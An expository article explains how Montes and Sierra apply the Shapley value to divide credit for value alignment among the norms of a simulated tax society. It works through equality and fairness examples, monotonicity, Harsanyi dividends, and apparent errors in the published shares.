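# Crediting Individual Norms for Value Alignment with the Shapley Value

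## Norms, value alignment and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a formula for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players gain by acting together, and economists and political scientists have used it ever since. In 2021 Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra, computer scientists at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, applied it to norms, the rules that govern a society of software agents. They had a way to measure how well a set of norms steers such a society towards a value such as equality. To work out how much each norm contributed, they treated the norms as the players. They described the idea briefly in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021) and more fully in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative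 Systems* (2022).

Designers have practical reasons to measure how much each rule contributes to value alignment. A rule that contributes nothing may be worth dropping, and one that produces most of the effect should be revised with care. But individual contributions are hard to separate because rules depend on one another. A fine for tax evasion does nothing if nobody catches the evaders, and catching them may do little if no penalty follows.

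### Norms and outcomes

Researchers who study multiagent systems, in which many agents act in a shared environment, use the word "norm" in two ways. A convention is a habit that spreads among the agents until most of them follow it, with no authority behind it. A prescriptive norm is a rule that a designer or authority imposes from outside on how agents may act or on what follows from their acts. Montes and Sierra deal only with prescriptive norms, so "norm" has that meaning here. Enforcement can be perfect, which makes forbidden acts impossible, or it can rely on detection and punishment.

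Norms often have adjustable settings. A parking norm has an amount for the fine, and a norm on access to television programmes has a yes-or-no entry for whether the viewer is under age. A norm set, which Montes and Sierra call a normative system, is all the norms in force, with every setting fixed. Raising the parking fine therefore creates a new norm set, even though the norms stay the same.

The reason to work on the rules rather than the agents is that whoever runs a trading platform or a shared online space controls its rules but seldom built the agents that use it. Some researchers try to build values into the way each agent reasons, but that requires access to the inside of every agent.

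Montes and Sierra follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as abstract standards that hold across situations. Equality, for example, may mean an effective redistribution of wealth in tax policy and an even split of the chores at home. Montes and Sierra therefore leave it to the designer to choose a concrete goal that represents the value in the case at hand before measuring alignment with it.

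Norms change incentives and close off options, which makes some states of the society more likely than others. A norm set is aligned with a value if the states it leads to score well when judged by that value. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, start instead from a fixed rate of support, between −1 and 1, that each norm has for each value. They weight these rates by how much the society prefers each value and add them up over the norm set. In their scheme, an airport's rule that passengers must register their passports supports safety by the same amount whatever other rules are in force, whereas on the outcome-based view its effect depends on what happens under the whole set.

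### Measuring alignment

The measurement begins with a semantics function, which takes a state, a complete description of the society at one moment, and returns a score for one value. A score of +1 means the state strongly promotes the value, −1 means it strongly opposes it, and 0 means it is neutral. For equality, the function might use the Gini index, a standard measure of how unevenly wealth is distributed in a population.

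Alignment is the expected score of the state in which the society ends up:

alignment of norm set N with value v = E[ f_v(final state under N) ]

Here f_v is the semantics function and E is the expected value, which is needed because outcomes depend partly on chance, since an inspection may or may not catch a given evader. This expectation can be worked out on paper only for the simplest societies, so Montes and Sierra estimate it by running a simulation many times over a fixed number of steps, scoring the last state of each run and averaging the scores. Because alignment is an average of these scores, it also lies between −1 and +1, and any estimate of it has some sampling error. The estimate also depends on the designer's choice of formula, and the method doesn't check whether that formula captures what people mean by equality.

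Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) defined an earlier, rather different version of the measure in *Value alignment*, a paper that dates back to 2019. This version used preferences between pairs of states. For a given agent and value, a number between −1 and +1 expressed how much the agent preferred the state after a step to the state before it. The alignment of a norm was the average of these numbers over every step of every path the society could take under that norm or, in practice, over a random sample of paths.

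Sierra and colleagues tested their approach on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each gain 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. They compared three tax norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. The players chose at random from the available moves for ten rounds in each of 20,000 sampled games. Sierra and colleagues defined four preferences that an agent might hold and call equality. The strictest depends only on the relative gap between the two players' accumulated gains, and the loosest depends only on the agent's own gain.

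On the strict reading, the graduated tax did best whenever one player always made the same move and the other varied. The flat tax did no better than no tax, since taking a third from both players leaves the relative gap unchanged. On the selfish reading, for an agent who always cooperates against a partner who varies, no tax did best, followed by the flat tax and then the graduated tax. When both players chose freely, no norm beat the others on any reading. So even in this tiny society, a norm's alignment depended on how the agents behaved and how the value was defined.

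In 2021 Montes and Sierra scored the final state directly instead of averaging over steps, and they scored it from the standpoint of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, who can see the whole society. They considered the change of standpoint the bigger departure, because it makes values a standard for legislation rather than something in an individual agent's mind. At that stage they presented both changes as choices for one example. Their 2022 paper includes the final state in the definition, though they add that a designer could score every state along the way and take the average or the minimum.

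The switch to final states hardly matters for some preferences. If the preference for one state over another is just the difference between their scores, as it is on the strict reading of equality, the intermediate terms cancel when one adds up the steps. This leaves the last score minus the starting score, divided by the number of steps, which ranks norm sets in the same order as the last score alone. For other kinds of preferences, the two measures can rank norm sets differently. The final-state version also doesn't account for the path to the final state, so two norm sets that lead to the same distribution of wealth receive the same alignment, even if one of them gets there through years of extreme inequality.

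### Dividing the credit

In cooperative game theory, a coalition is a group of players, and the description of a game gives one number for each coalition, the amount that the group can obtain. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that this description omits the strategies behind the numbers. The same kind of description applies to norms. A coalition is any subset of the norms switched on while the rest are switched off, and its number is the resulting alignment. Montes and Sierra switch a norm off by replacing its settings with neutral ones, the baseline. The marginal contribution of a norm to a coalition is the change in alignment when the designer adds that norm to it.

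A hypothetical tax office has two norms. A detection norm requires inspections that find evaders, and a fine norm sets the penalty for those found. With neither in force, alignment with fairness is 0. Detection alone leaves it at 0 because nothing happens to the evaders, and the fine alone leaves it at 0 because nobody has to pay it. With both in force, alignment is 1.

If the designer credits each norm by testing it alone, each gets 0, which leaves the whole gain unexplained. The designer could instead use the leave-one-out loss, which is the alignment lost when one norm is removed from the full set. Each norm then gets 1, and the two credits add up to twice the gain. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a game with the same structure to show why players cannot all receive what the group would lose without them.

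Shapley asked how much taking part in a game is worth to a player, and his answer was an average. He first gave it in a RAND memorandum, *Notes on the N-Person Game — II* (1951), and then published it in *A value for n-person games* (1953). In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

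To see what "at random" means, imagine that the designer switches the norms on one at a time, in some order, and notes how much alignment changes at each step. Do this for every possible order. The share of a norm, which is the name used here for its Shapley value, is the average of the changes that occur when that norm comes in:

share of norm i = (1 / n!) × Σ over all orders of [ A(norms before i, plus i) − A(norms before i) ]

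where n is the number of norms, n! the number of possible orders, and A the alignment of a coalition.

Many orders repeat the same comparison, since all that matters is which norms came before i and not how they lined up. Collecting the repeats gives the form that Montes and Sierra use as their definition:

share of norm i = Σ over all coalitions S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ A(S plus i) − A(S) ]

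|S| is the number of norms in the coalition S. The factorials only count orders: there are |S|! ways to arrange the norms that come before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after. With four norms, a given norm can join eight different coalitions. Joining the empty coalition has a weight of 1/4, and so does joining all three of the others, while each of the six coalitions of one or two norms has a weight of 1/12. Every coalition size therefore has the same total weight.

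The tax office's two norms, detection and the fine, can be added in only two orders. Whichever comes first adds 0 and the other then adds 1, so each norm averages (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. The subset formula gives the same result. Detection can join either the empty coalition or the fine, each with weight 0! × 1! / 2! = 1/2, so its share is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5.

The share of 0.5 comes from splitting a joint gain fairly, in a sense that the next few paragraphs make exact. It does not predict what will happen if the designer repeals a norm. In this tax office, detection changes alignment by either 0 or 1, depending on the fine, and never by 0.5.

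The Shapley value would be unnecessary if norms did not interact. If alignment were a sum with one fixed term per norm, as in the scheme of Serramia and colleagues, each norm would make the same marginal contribution to every coalition, and its Shapley value would equal its own term.

### The four properties

The justification for averaging over orders is a theorem showing that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies efficiency, the null-player property, symmetry and additivity. (Some sources list three properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* words the efficiency axiom broadly enough to cover null players too.) Shapley had payoffs to people in mind, and he took two assumptions from earlier game theory, that players can transfer utility to one another and that the numbers for the coalitions describe the game adequately. Norms collect no payoff,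 so the formula divides credit among them instead. The second assumption still matters because a norm's share doesn't reflect anything that the alignment numbers leave out, such as its cost or the burden it puts on honest people.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total being divided. In a textbook game the empty coalition obtains nothing, but a society with all its norms switched off still has a distribution of wealth with its own alignment score. Montes and Sierra prove that the shares add up to the improvement over this baseline, which is the alignment of the full norm set minus the alignment of the baseline. In any one order, the changes run step by step from the baseline to the full set, so they add up to the difference between the two, and averaging over orders does not alter the sum. Since alignment can rise from −1 to +1, the total can be as large as 2.

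Under the null-player property, a null norm, which does not change the alignment of any coalition it joins, gets a share of 0. If the tax office also had a norm on the colour of its envelopes, there would be six orders instead of two. The envelope norm would add 0 in each of them, and detection and the fine would keep their 0.5.

A share of 0 does not prove that a norm is null, so removing every norm with a share of 0 can change alignment. Suppose a city has two norms against traffic jams, a toll and a ban on driving on certain days. Alignment is 0 with neither, 0.4 with the toll alone and 0.5 with the ban alone. Together they push so much traffic into the suburbs that alignment is only 0.1. The toll adds 0.4 when it comes first and subtracts 0.4 when it comes second, so its share is 0. But it is not null, because repealing it and keeping the ban would raise alignment from 0.1 to 0.5. Montes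 and Sierra show that a share of 0 does identify a null norm if the norm set is monotone, meaning that adding a norm to any coalition never lowers alignment. No contribution is then negative, so the average can be 0 only if every contribution is 0.

By symmetry, two norms get equal shares if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them. Detection and the fine are symmetric in this sense, and efficiency requires their shares to sum to 1, so each gets 1/2 without any need for a formula. The shares don't depend on what the norms cost, though inspections may cost a great deal and a fine almost nothing.

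Additivity means that if the scores in one game are the sums of the scores in two other games with the same players, each player's Shapley value in that game is the sum of its Shapley values in the other two. This is useful to a designer who cares about two values, such as equality and fairness. If the combined score is half the equality score plus half the fairness score, each norm's share of the combined score is half its share for equality plus half its share for fairness, so the designer doesn't need to compute new Shapley values.

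Montes and Sierra found additivity of little use for combining values, because it works only when the combination is linear. In their tax simulation they multiply the scores for equality and fairness, so that neither value can make up for the lack of the other. Raising equality by 0.5 then adds 0.1 to the product when fairness is 0.2, and 0.4 when fairness is 0.8, so the shares for the separate values no longer determine the shares for the combination. Additivity is still useful however the values are combined, because alignment is an average over simulation runs, and a norm's share is therefore the average of its shares in the individual runs.

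Two later results suggest that the claim to uniqueness holds even if additivity seldom applies. In one of them, *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the axioms determine the value of a given game even when applied only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames. A designer with one norm set therefore need not decide whether the axioms hold for every possible norm set.

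Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with a single condition called strong monotonicity, which is unrelated to monotone norm sets. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same from one game to another, the player's value must not fall. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this condition uniquely determines the Shapley value. It seems a more natural requirement for norms than additivity, because if a designer revises the rules and a norm now contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit should not shrink. Young's proof covers games in which two separate groups never lose by joining forces. The toll and the driving ban violate that assumption, since their joint value of 0.1 is less than the sum of their separate values, 0.4 and 0.5. The Shapley value still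 satisfies strong monotonicity in such a case, because it is a sum of marginal contributions with positive weights, but the 1982 proof does not rule out another formula that also meets all three conditions there.

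## A simulated tax system designed for equality

Montes and Sierra test their method on a simulated society of 200 agents. Each agent starts with an amount of wealth drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. In every round the agents pay a tax into a common fund, the fund earns a fixed 5%, and the agents get all of it back. Ten of the agents are evaders, who try to skip the tax in every round but receive their part of the fund like everyone else.

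The agents don't make decisions. The evaders always try to evade, and the other 190 always pay. To focus on the norms, Montes and Sierra left out reasoning about whether to obey, and they describe the number of evaders as arbitrary. They had already warned in 2021 that the model is no substitute for a real tax code. But it is small enough for a designer to simulate every coalition of norms, which makes it useful for examining how the shares arise and how far they can be trusted.

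### Four norms and a score

In each round, the model ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, from group 1 (the poorest) to group 5 (the richest). An agent can move between groups as its wealth changes. Four norms, which Montes and Sierra label n1 to n4, then apply.

The tax norm sets the fraction of their wealth that members of each group pay. The redistribution norm sets the fraction of the fund that goes back to each group, whose members split it equally. These five fractions must add up to 1. The detection norm sets the chance of catching an evader in each round. Montes and Sierra cap this chance at one half because real tax authorities have trouble finding evaders. The fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax. Nobody can go into debt, so an evader that cannot afford the full amount pays all it has.

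| Norm | What it sets | Setting designed for equality | Baseline setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax (n1) | Fraction of wealth paid by groups 1 to 5 | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 0% for every group |
| Redistribution (n2) | Fraction of the fund going to groups 1 to 5 | 20%, 22%, 19%, 26%, 13% | 20% for every group |
| Detection (n3) | Chance of catching an evader in a round | 44% | 0% |
| Fine (n4) | Extra charge on top of the evaded tax | 61% | 0% |

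The semantics function for equality uses the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything:

equality score = 1 − 2 × Gini

Gini = Σ over all pairs (i, j) of |x_i − x_j| / (2 × m² × x̄)

Here x_i is the wealth of agent i, m is the number of agents and x̄ is their average wealth. Wealth distributed uniformly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about 0.33, so the society starts with a score of about 0.34.

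Montes and Sierra found the settings in the table with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines the best candidates in a population. They let the search stop once a candidate scored above 0.9, so the settings are very good but not necessarily the best possible. With these settings, the alignment with equality is 0.95, which corresponds to a Gini index of only 0.025 after ten rounds.

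Montes and Sierra attribute the society's equality to fairly similar tax rates, which make richer agents pay more in absolute terms, and to the return of the fund in fairly similar portions. Higher rates might overshoot and make the rich and the poor change places. One round worked by hand shows that nearly all of the levelling happens when the money is returned. The example ignores evaders and starts with five groups whose average wealth is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. After the tax, these averages are 8, 21.3, 37, 45.5 and 65.7. Their Gini index falls only from 0.320 to 0.315, because it measures relative differences and every group has given up a broadly similar fraction of its wealth. Returning an equal amount to every agent, about 15.2, lowers the index to 0.220. The split designed for equality lowers it slightly further, to 0.208.

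### From sixteen coalitions to four shares

Four norms can form 2⁴ = 16 coalitions, including the empty one and the full set. The last column of the following table gives the weight that the formula for a norm's share assigns to that norm joining a coalition of the size shown.

| Norms switched on | Coalitions | Weight of joining |
|---|---|---|
| None | the baseline | 1/4 |
| One | n1; n2; n3; n4 | 1/12 |
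| Two | n1 n2; n1 n3; n1 n4; n2 n3; n2 n4; n3 n4 | 1/12 |
| Three | n1 n2 n3; n1 n2 n4; n1 n3 n4; n2 n3 n4 | 1/4 |
| Four | the full set | – |

To simulate a coalition, the designer keeps the designed settings of the norms in it and sets the others to their baseline. In the coalition of n1 and n3, for example, the five groups pay 20%, 29%, 26%, 35% and 27%, and the authorities catch an evader 44% of the time. Each group gets back a fifth of the fund, and evaders who are caught pay the tax they owed but no fine. Montes and Sierra chose the baseline so that the society does not change when all four norms are off, and they confirmed this by simulation.

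The designer then runs the simulation 500 times for ten rounds each, scores the distribution of wealth at the end of every run, and averages the 500 scores to get the alignment of one coalition. Repeating this for all sixteen coalitions takes 8,000 runs, and the sixteen results are enough to compute the shares of all four norms.

For the detection norm, writing A(1,3) for the alignment with n1 and n3 switched on, the calculation is:

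share of n3 = 1/4 × [A(3) − A(none)]
+ 1/12 × [A(1,3) − A(1)] + 1/12 × [A(2,3) − A(2)] + 1/12 × [A(3,4) − A(4)]
+ 1/12 × [A(1,2,3) − A(1,2)] + 1/12 × [A(1,3,4) − A(1,4)] + 1/12 × [A(2,3,4) − A(2,4)]
+ 1/4 × [A(1,2,3,4) − A(1,2,4)]

The formulas for the other three norms have the same form. The research project VALAWAI offers the two stages as separate software components. The *Alignment calculator* simulates a society and averages the scores, and the *Shapley calculator* switches norms off by substituting their baseline settings. The user has to supply a model of the society and a semantics function.

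The shares hold only for this norm set. If a designer adds a fifth norm, the search for good settings has to start over, which Montes (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, called a major limitation of the method. The number of coalitions also doubles to 32.

For equality, Montes and Sierra obtained these shares:

- tax norm: 0.50
- redistribution norm: 0.03
- detection norm: 0.07
- fine norm: 0.01

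The tax norm gets more than four fifths of the credit. In their 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra gave the detection norm 0.08 with the same settings and number of runs. The difference is probably sampling error, and if so, the fine norm's 0.01 is no larger than that error.

In the worked round, collecting taxes by itself barely changed the Gini index. This counts against Montes and Sierra's conjecture that the wealth distribution narrows as soon as the authorities have collected the taxes, before anyone gets money back. They cite the tax norm's large share as support, but that share is large because taxes fill the fund, which is returned in equal fifths even when the redistribution norm counts as switched off. The redistribution norm gets credit only for the difference between its own split and an equal one.

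### Why the shares add up to 0.61

The four shares add up to 0.61 and not to 0.95 because they divide only the improvement over the baseline, which has an alignment of 0.34. To see why the sum always comes out this way, suppose the designer switches the norms on in the order n1, n3, n4, n2. The four changes in alignment are:

[A(1) − A(none)] + [A(1,3) − A(1)] + [A(1,3,4) − A(1,3)] + [A(1,2,3,4) − A(1,3,4)]

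Each intermediate alignment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only A(1,2,3,4) − A(none) remains. This is called a telescoping sum.

The other 23 orders give the same total, and so does the average over all 24, which is the sum of the shares:

Σ over norms of share = (1/n!) × Σ over orders of [A(full set) − A(none)] = A(full set) − A(none)

For equality, the right-hand side is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61, and the left-hand side is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.61. This agreement is a good check on the arithmetic and the code, but it is not evidence about the society, because the two sides would agree for any sixteen numbers a simulation produced.

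The shares would add up to the full 0.95 only if the baseline had an alignment of 0. Montes and Sierra decided against such a baseline, partly because they do not know whether one always exists and partly because its settings would be hard to interpret. In the tax model, an alignment of 0 means a Gini index of 0.5, so the "absence" of norms would have to make the society considerably more unequal than it was at the start.

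### Monotone norm sets and null norms

Montes and Sierra next ask whether the three norms with small shares have any effect. The toll had a share of 0 because its effects cancelled out, so they first test whether the norm set is monotone, which would rule out such cancellation.

The test adds one norm at a time. It compares alignment before and after the addition, for every coalition and every norm outside it. With four norms there are 32 such comparisons, and the test fails if alignment falls in any of them. Adding several norms at once needs no separate test, because a designer can reach any larger coalition by adding the missing norms one by one, and if no single step lowers alignment, the whole sequence cannot.

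The norm set designed for equality passed, but the sets designed for fairness and for both values together failed. The test compares simulation averages without accounting for sampling error, so a very small harmful effect could go undetected, or a harmless norm could fail by chance.

Montes and Sierra conclude that every norm except the tax norm is null "(or close to null)" for equality, because a norm with a share of 0 in a monotone set must be null.

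The words in brackets go further than the result they rest on, which covers a share of exactly 0. The published shares are 0.03, 0.07 and 0.01. A small share does limit how much a norm can contribute, but the limit is looser than one might expect. Joining the other three norms has a weight of 1/4, and the remaining seven terms in the formula cannot be negative. So a quarter of what the norm adds to the other three can be at most its share:

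contribution to the other three norms ≤ 4 × share

This contribution is also the norm's leave-one-out loss. It could be as large as 0.12 for the redistribution norm, 0.28 for the detection norm and 0.04 for the fine norm. A loss of 0.28 would raise the Gini index by 0.14, from 0.025 to 0.165, half the society's initial inequality. Contributions to coalitions of one or two norms can be even larger, because each has a weight of 1/12. The redistribution norm could add up to 0.36 to one of those coalitions and still have a share of 0.03.

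The limit also loosens as the number of norms grows. In a monotone set of n norms, a norm's contribution when it joins all the others has a weight of 1/n in its share, so its leave-one-out loss can be up to n times that share. With twenty norms, a norm with a share of 0.01 could have a loss as high as 0.20.

### What the small shares conceal

These limits show what is possible but not what happens in the model. Montes and Sierra publish the four shares but not the sixteen alignments used to calculate them, so readers cannot look up the leave-one-out losses. However, the model's rules narrow the range considerably.

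If the tax norm is off, nobody owes tax. The fund then stays empty and alignment remains at 0.34 whichever other norms are on, assuming that the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax, which is the natural reading of both papers. If the detection norm is off, nobody pays a fine, so the fine norm has no effect. The sixteen coalitions therefore have at most seven different alignments.

With these equalities put into the formulas for the shares, most of the terms cancel when one adds the shares of the redistribution and fine norms to twice the share of the detection norm:

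2 × share of n3 + share of n2 + share of n4 = A(1,2,3,4) − ½ × [A(1) + A(1,2)]

The left-hand side is 0.14 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.18. A(1,2,3,4) is 0.95, so the average of A(1) and A(1,2) has to be 0.77. Both are tax systems without detection, one with equal redistribution and the other with the split designed for equality.

Because the norm set is monotone, A(1,2) is at least as high as A(1), so it cannot be below 0.77. The step from A(1) to A(1,2) has a total weight of 1/6 in the redistribution norm's share, since it occurs both with and without the fine norm. That share is 0.03, so the step can be at most 0.18. A(1,2) is therefore between 0.77 and 0.86, and A(1) is between 0.68 and 0.77. Rounding in the published shares could move these limits by a few hundredths.

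Removing the detection norm from the full set leaves taxes, redistribution and a fine that nobody pays, so the resulting alignment is A(1,2). Alignment would fall by between 0.09 and 0.18, and the Gini index would rise from 0.025 to between 0.07 and 0.115, roughly tripling at the least. This makes it hard to call the detection norm "close to null".

As the worked round shows, an evader who is never caught pays nothing and, with an equal split, receives about 15 every round. Over ten rounds this adds up to roughly 150, while the wealth of honest agents converges on about 50. Ten such evaders, only 5% of the population, are enough to keep the Gini index well above 0.025. The redistribution norm may limit this effect, because successful evaders end up in the richest group, which is designed to receive 13% of the fund instead of 20%.

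The description fits the fine norm better. Removing it from the full set lowers alignment by at most 0.04, and its share is so small that it could be sampling error. But the evidence supports calling it unimportant only at these settings, where detection is at 44%.

If the designer accepts Montes and Sierra's reading and keeps only the tax norm, alignment would fall from 0.95 to A(1), which is between 0.68 and 0.77. The loss would be between 0.18 and 0.27, which is more than the three discarded norms' combined share of 0.11. The shares understate the loss because they average over every order in which the norms could come into force. In half of these orders, the detection norm joins before the tax norm and contributes nothing, because there is no tax to evade. The same is true of the redistribution and fine norms. These orders count fully towards the shares, but they don't apply to a designer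 who already has taxes in place and is deciding what else to keep.

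## The same tax system designed for fairness and for both values

Montes and Sierra also searched for settings of the same four norms that serve fairness, and for settings that serve both fairness and equality. The tax norm got more than four fifths of the credit for equality. In these two norm sets it gets the smallest share, 0.00 in the combined one, even though the other three norms have no effect without it.

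### Pushing evaders into the poorest group

Fairness here means that evaders should suffer for their evasion, so the semantics function looks at where they end up:

fairness score = 2 × (fraction of evaders in group 1) − 1

The alignment score is +1 if all ten evaders finish in group 1, the 40 poorest agents, and −1 if none do. Wealth is random at the start, so about a fifth of the evaders begin in group 1, which gives a score of about −0.6 (Montes and Sierra measured −0.59). With the settings designed for fairness, the score is 0.93, which means 96% or 97% of evaders finish in group 1.

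| | Designed for fairness | Designed for both values |
|---|---|---|
| Tax paid by groups 1 to 5 | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% | 2%, 79%, 56%, 65%, 59% |
| Fund going to groups 1 to 5 | 2%, 23%, 42%, 24%, 9% | 2%, 28%, 25%, 35%, 10% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 45% | 31% |
| Fine on top of the evaded tax | 56% | 77% |
| Alignment of the baseline | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Alignment of the full set | 0.93 | 0.66 |
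| Share of the tax norm (n1) | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Share of the redistribution norm (n2) | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Share of the detection norm (n3) | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Share of the fine norm (n4) | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Detection and fines are hardly harsher in the fairness set than in the set designed for equality, where the detection rate was 44% and the fine rate was 61%. Evaders even save money on average, because the authorities catch them in 45% of rounds and then charge them 1.56 times the tax. An evader's expected payment is therefore at most 0.45 × 1.56 = 70% of what an honest agent with the same wealth pays.

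Montes and Sierra attribute the result to norms that collect heavily from the upper groups, where undetected evaders gather, and give most of the proceeds to the middle groups and almost nothing to group 1. The arithmetic supports this. Tax and fine total 112% of an evader's wealth in group 4 and 103% in group 5, so an evader caught there loses everything. It then falls into group 1, whose 40 members share 2% of the fund, and can hardly leave. Few evaders avoid this for long, since the chance of escaping detection for all ten rounds is about 1 in 400.

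The trap depends on all four norms. Without the fine, a caught evader in group 4 would keep 28% of its wealth, just as an honest agent does. If the fund were split equally, a ruined evader would soon recover. This explains why redistribution, detection and the fine have such similar shares. In 2021, Montes and Sierra put the fine's share at 0.41 and inferred from its third place that an extra fine matters less once the authorities have found the evaders and redirected their money. A year later they ranked it roughly level with redistribution, which fits the mechanism better.

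### Both values at once

For the combined case, Montes and Sierra multiply the equality score of each final state by its fairness score. If both scores are negative, they make the product negative too, so that a state that fails on both values does not get a positive score. The baseline scores 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness. The product of these scores is −0.20, close to the published combined alignment of −0.22. The best norm set they found has a combined alignment of 0.66.

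The shares should therefore add up to 0.66 − (−0.22) = 0.88, which is the figure in the paper's table of totals. But the four printed shares add up to 0.83. Rounding can change a sum of four shares by at most 0.02, so at least one published number must be wrong.

The 0.66 may be a misprint. Montes and Sierra report that the same norm set scores 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness, and the product of these is 0.62. In their other norm sets, the product of the two separate scores is within about 0.01 of the combined score. If the full set's combined score is really about 0.62, the total to divide is 0.84, which the printed shares match after rounding. That would still not explain the 0.88 in the table. The zero for the tax norm is probably not a misprint, because Montes and Sierra call it surprising in their text.

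### How a necessary norm can get a share of zero

A share of 0 identifies a null norm only in a monotone norm set, and neither of these sets passed the monotonicity test. In the combined set, the tax norm is far from null, because the other three norms alone leave the society's alignment at its baseline of −0.22, and adding the tax norm raises it to 0.66.

Its average can be 0 only if it does comparable harm in other coalitions. It does harm when detection is off, because evaders then grow richer than the honest agents.

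An invented game with three norms (tax, detection and fine) has the same pattern. Without the tax norm, alignment is 0 whichever other norms are active. The table shows the effect of adding the tax norm to each coalition of the other two.

| Norms already on | Alignment before | Alignment after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1/3 |
| Fine | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1/6 |
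| Detection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Detection and fine | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 | 1/3 |

share of the tax norm = 1/3 × (−0.4) + 1/6 × (−0.4) + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0

Detection gets 0.4 and the fine gets 0.2, which together make up the full 0.6, although neither could achieve anything without taxes.

Patterns like this also affect the search for good settings. Montes and Sierra considered a shortcut for monotone norm sets, in which the designer starts at the baseline and optimises one setting at a time. They advise against it because nobody can know in advance whether the best norm set will be monotone. In the invented game, a designer who added only norms that raise alignment would never leave the baseline, because neither detection nor the fine changes alignment on its own, and taxes lower it.

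### Complements, substitutes and conflicts

The shares contain no information about how norms affect one another. Two norms are complements if they achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone, as detection and the fine did in the hypothetical tax office. They are substitutes if one makes the other partly or wholly redundant, and they conflict if adding one to the other lowers alignment.

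Traffic rules can conflict with each other. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) simulated cars that meet at a junction. A car gets a reward of 0.7 if it stops, 1 if it goes while the other stops, and 0 if both go and collide. One possible norm makes the car on the left give way, and another the car on the right. If the score is the average reward, either norm alone scores 0.85, but the two together score only 0.7 because both cars stop.

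The following table compares this pair with three others. Alignment is 0 in each case when both norms are off. The identity checks are hypothetical.

| Pair of norms | First alone | Second alone | Both | Dividend | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and fine (tax office) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Two equivalent identity checks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Left gives way, right gives way | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
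| Toll and driving ban | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 and 0.1 |

The dividend in the fifth column is the joint result minus what each norm achieves alone. It is positive for complements and negative for both substitutes and conflicts. To tell substitutes from conflicts, the designer must check whether adding the second norm lowers alignment. The shares don't help, because two unrelated norms that each add 0.35 would have the same shares as the two give-way rules.

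For larger coalitions, the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of a coalition's alignment that is not due to any smaller coalition within it:

d(S) = A(S) − A(none) − Σ of d(T) over all smaller non-empty coalitions T within S

In the invented game, the tax norm has a dividend of −0.4 by itself. Taxes and detection together have an alignment of 0, so their dividend is 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4. All three norms together have an alignment of 0.6, and the dividends of the smaller coalitions sum to 0, so the dividend of the full coalition is 0.6. The remaining dividends are 0.

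The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

share of norm i = Σ of d(S) / |S| over all coalitions S that contain i

We can see why by again imagining that the designer switches the norms on in a random order. A coalition's dividend is added when its last member is switched on, and each member is equally likely to be last. The tax norm's Shapley value is therefore −0.4 + 0.4/2 + 0.6/3 = 0. The loss it causes alone counts in full, while the gains it produces with other norms are split equally with them.

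### What the published shares reveal about interactions

The four published shares are not enough to recover the fifteen dividends of the four norms. Nine of the dividends are zero, because the other norms have no effect without taxes and the fine has no effect without detection. The shares give only four equations for the remaining six.

Some combinations can be worked out all the same. The tax norm and the detection norm get equal parts of every dividend that involves them both, so these parts cancel when one share is subtracted from the other. Only the tax norm's own dividend and half of its dividend with redistribution remain:

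share of n1 − share of n3 = d(1) + ½ × d(1,2) = ½ × [A(1) + A(1,2)] − A(none)

For fairness, the left-hand side is 0.19 − 0.46 = −0.27, so the average of A(1) and A(1,2), the two tax systems without detection, is −0.59 − 0.27 = −0.86. No score can be below −1, so both scores lie between −1 and −0.72, which is worse than the baseline even after allowing for rounding. This drop is one of the falls in alignment that made the fairness set fail the monotonicity test. For equality, the same difference is 0.50 − 0.07 = +0.43, because taxes reduce inequality even when evaders are not caught.

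In the combined case the difference is −0.25, which puts the average at about −0.47, well below the baseline of −0.22. Taxes without detection do harm here too, and the resulting negative contributions bring the tax norm's share down to 0.

A designer who wants one number for each pair of norms can use the Shapley interaction index. It averages how much more one norm contributes when the other is present:

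index of i and j = Σ over coalitions S without i and j of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ A(S plus i and j) − A(S plus i) − A(S plus j) + A(S) ]

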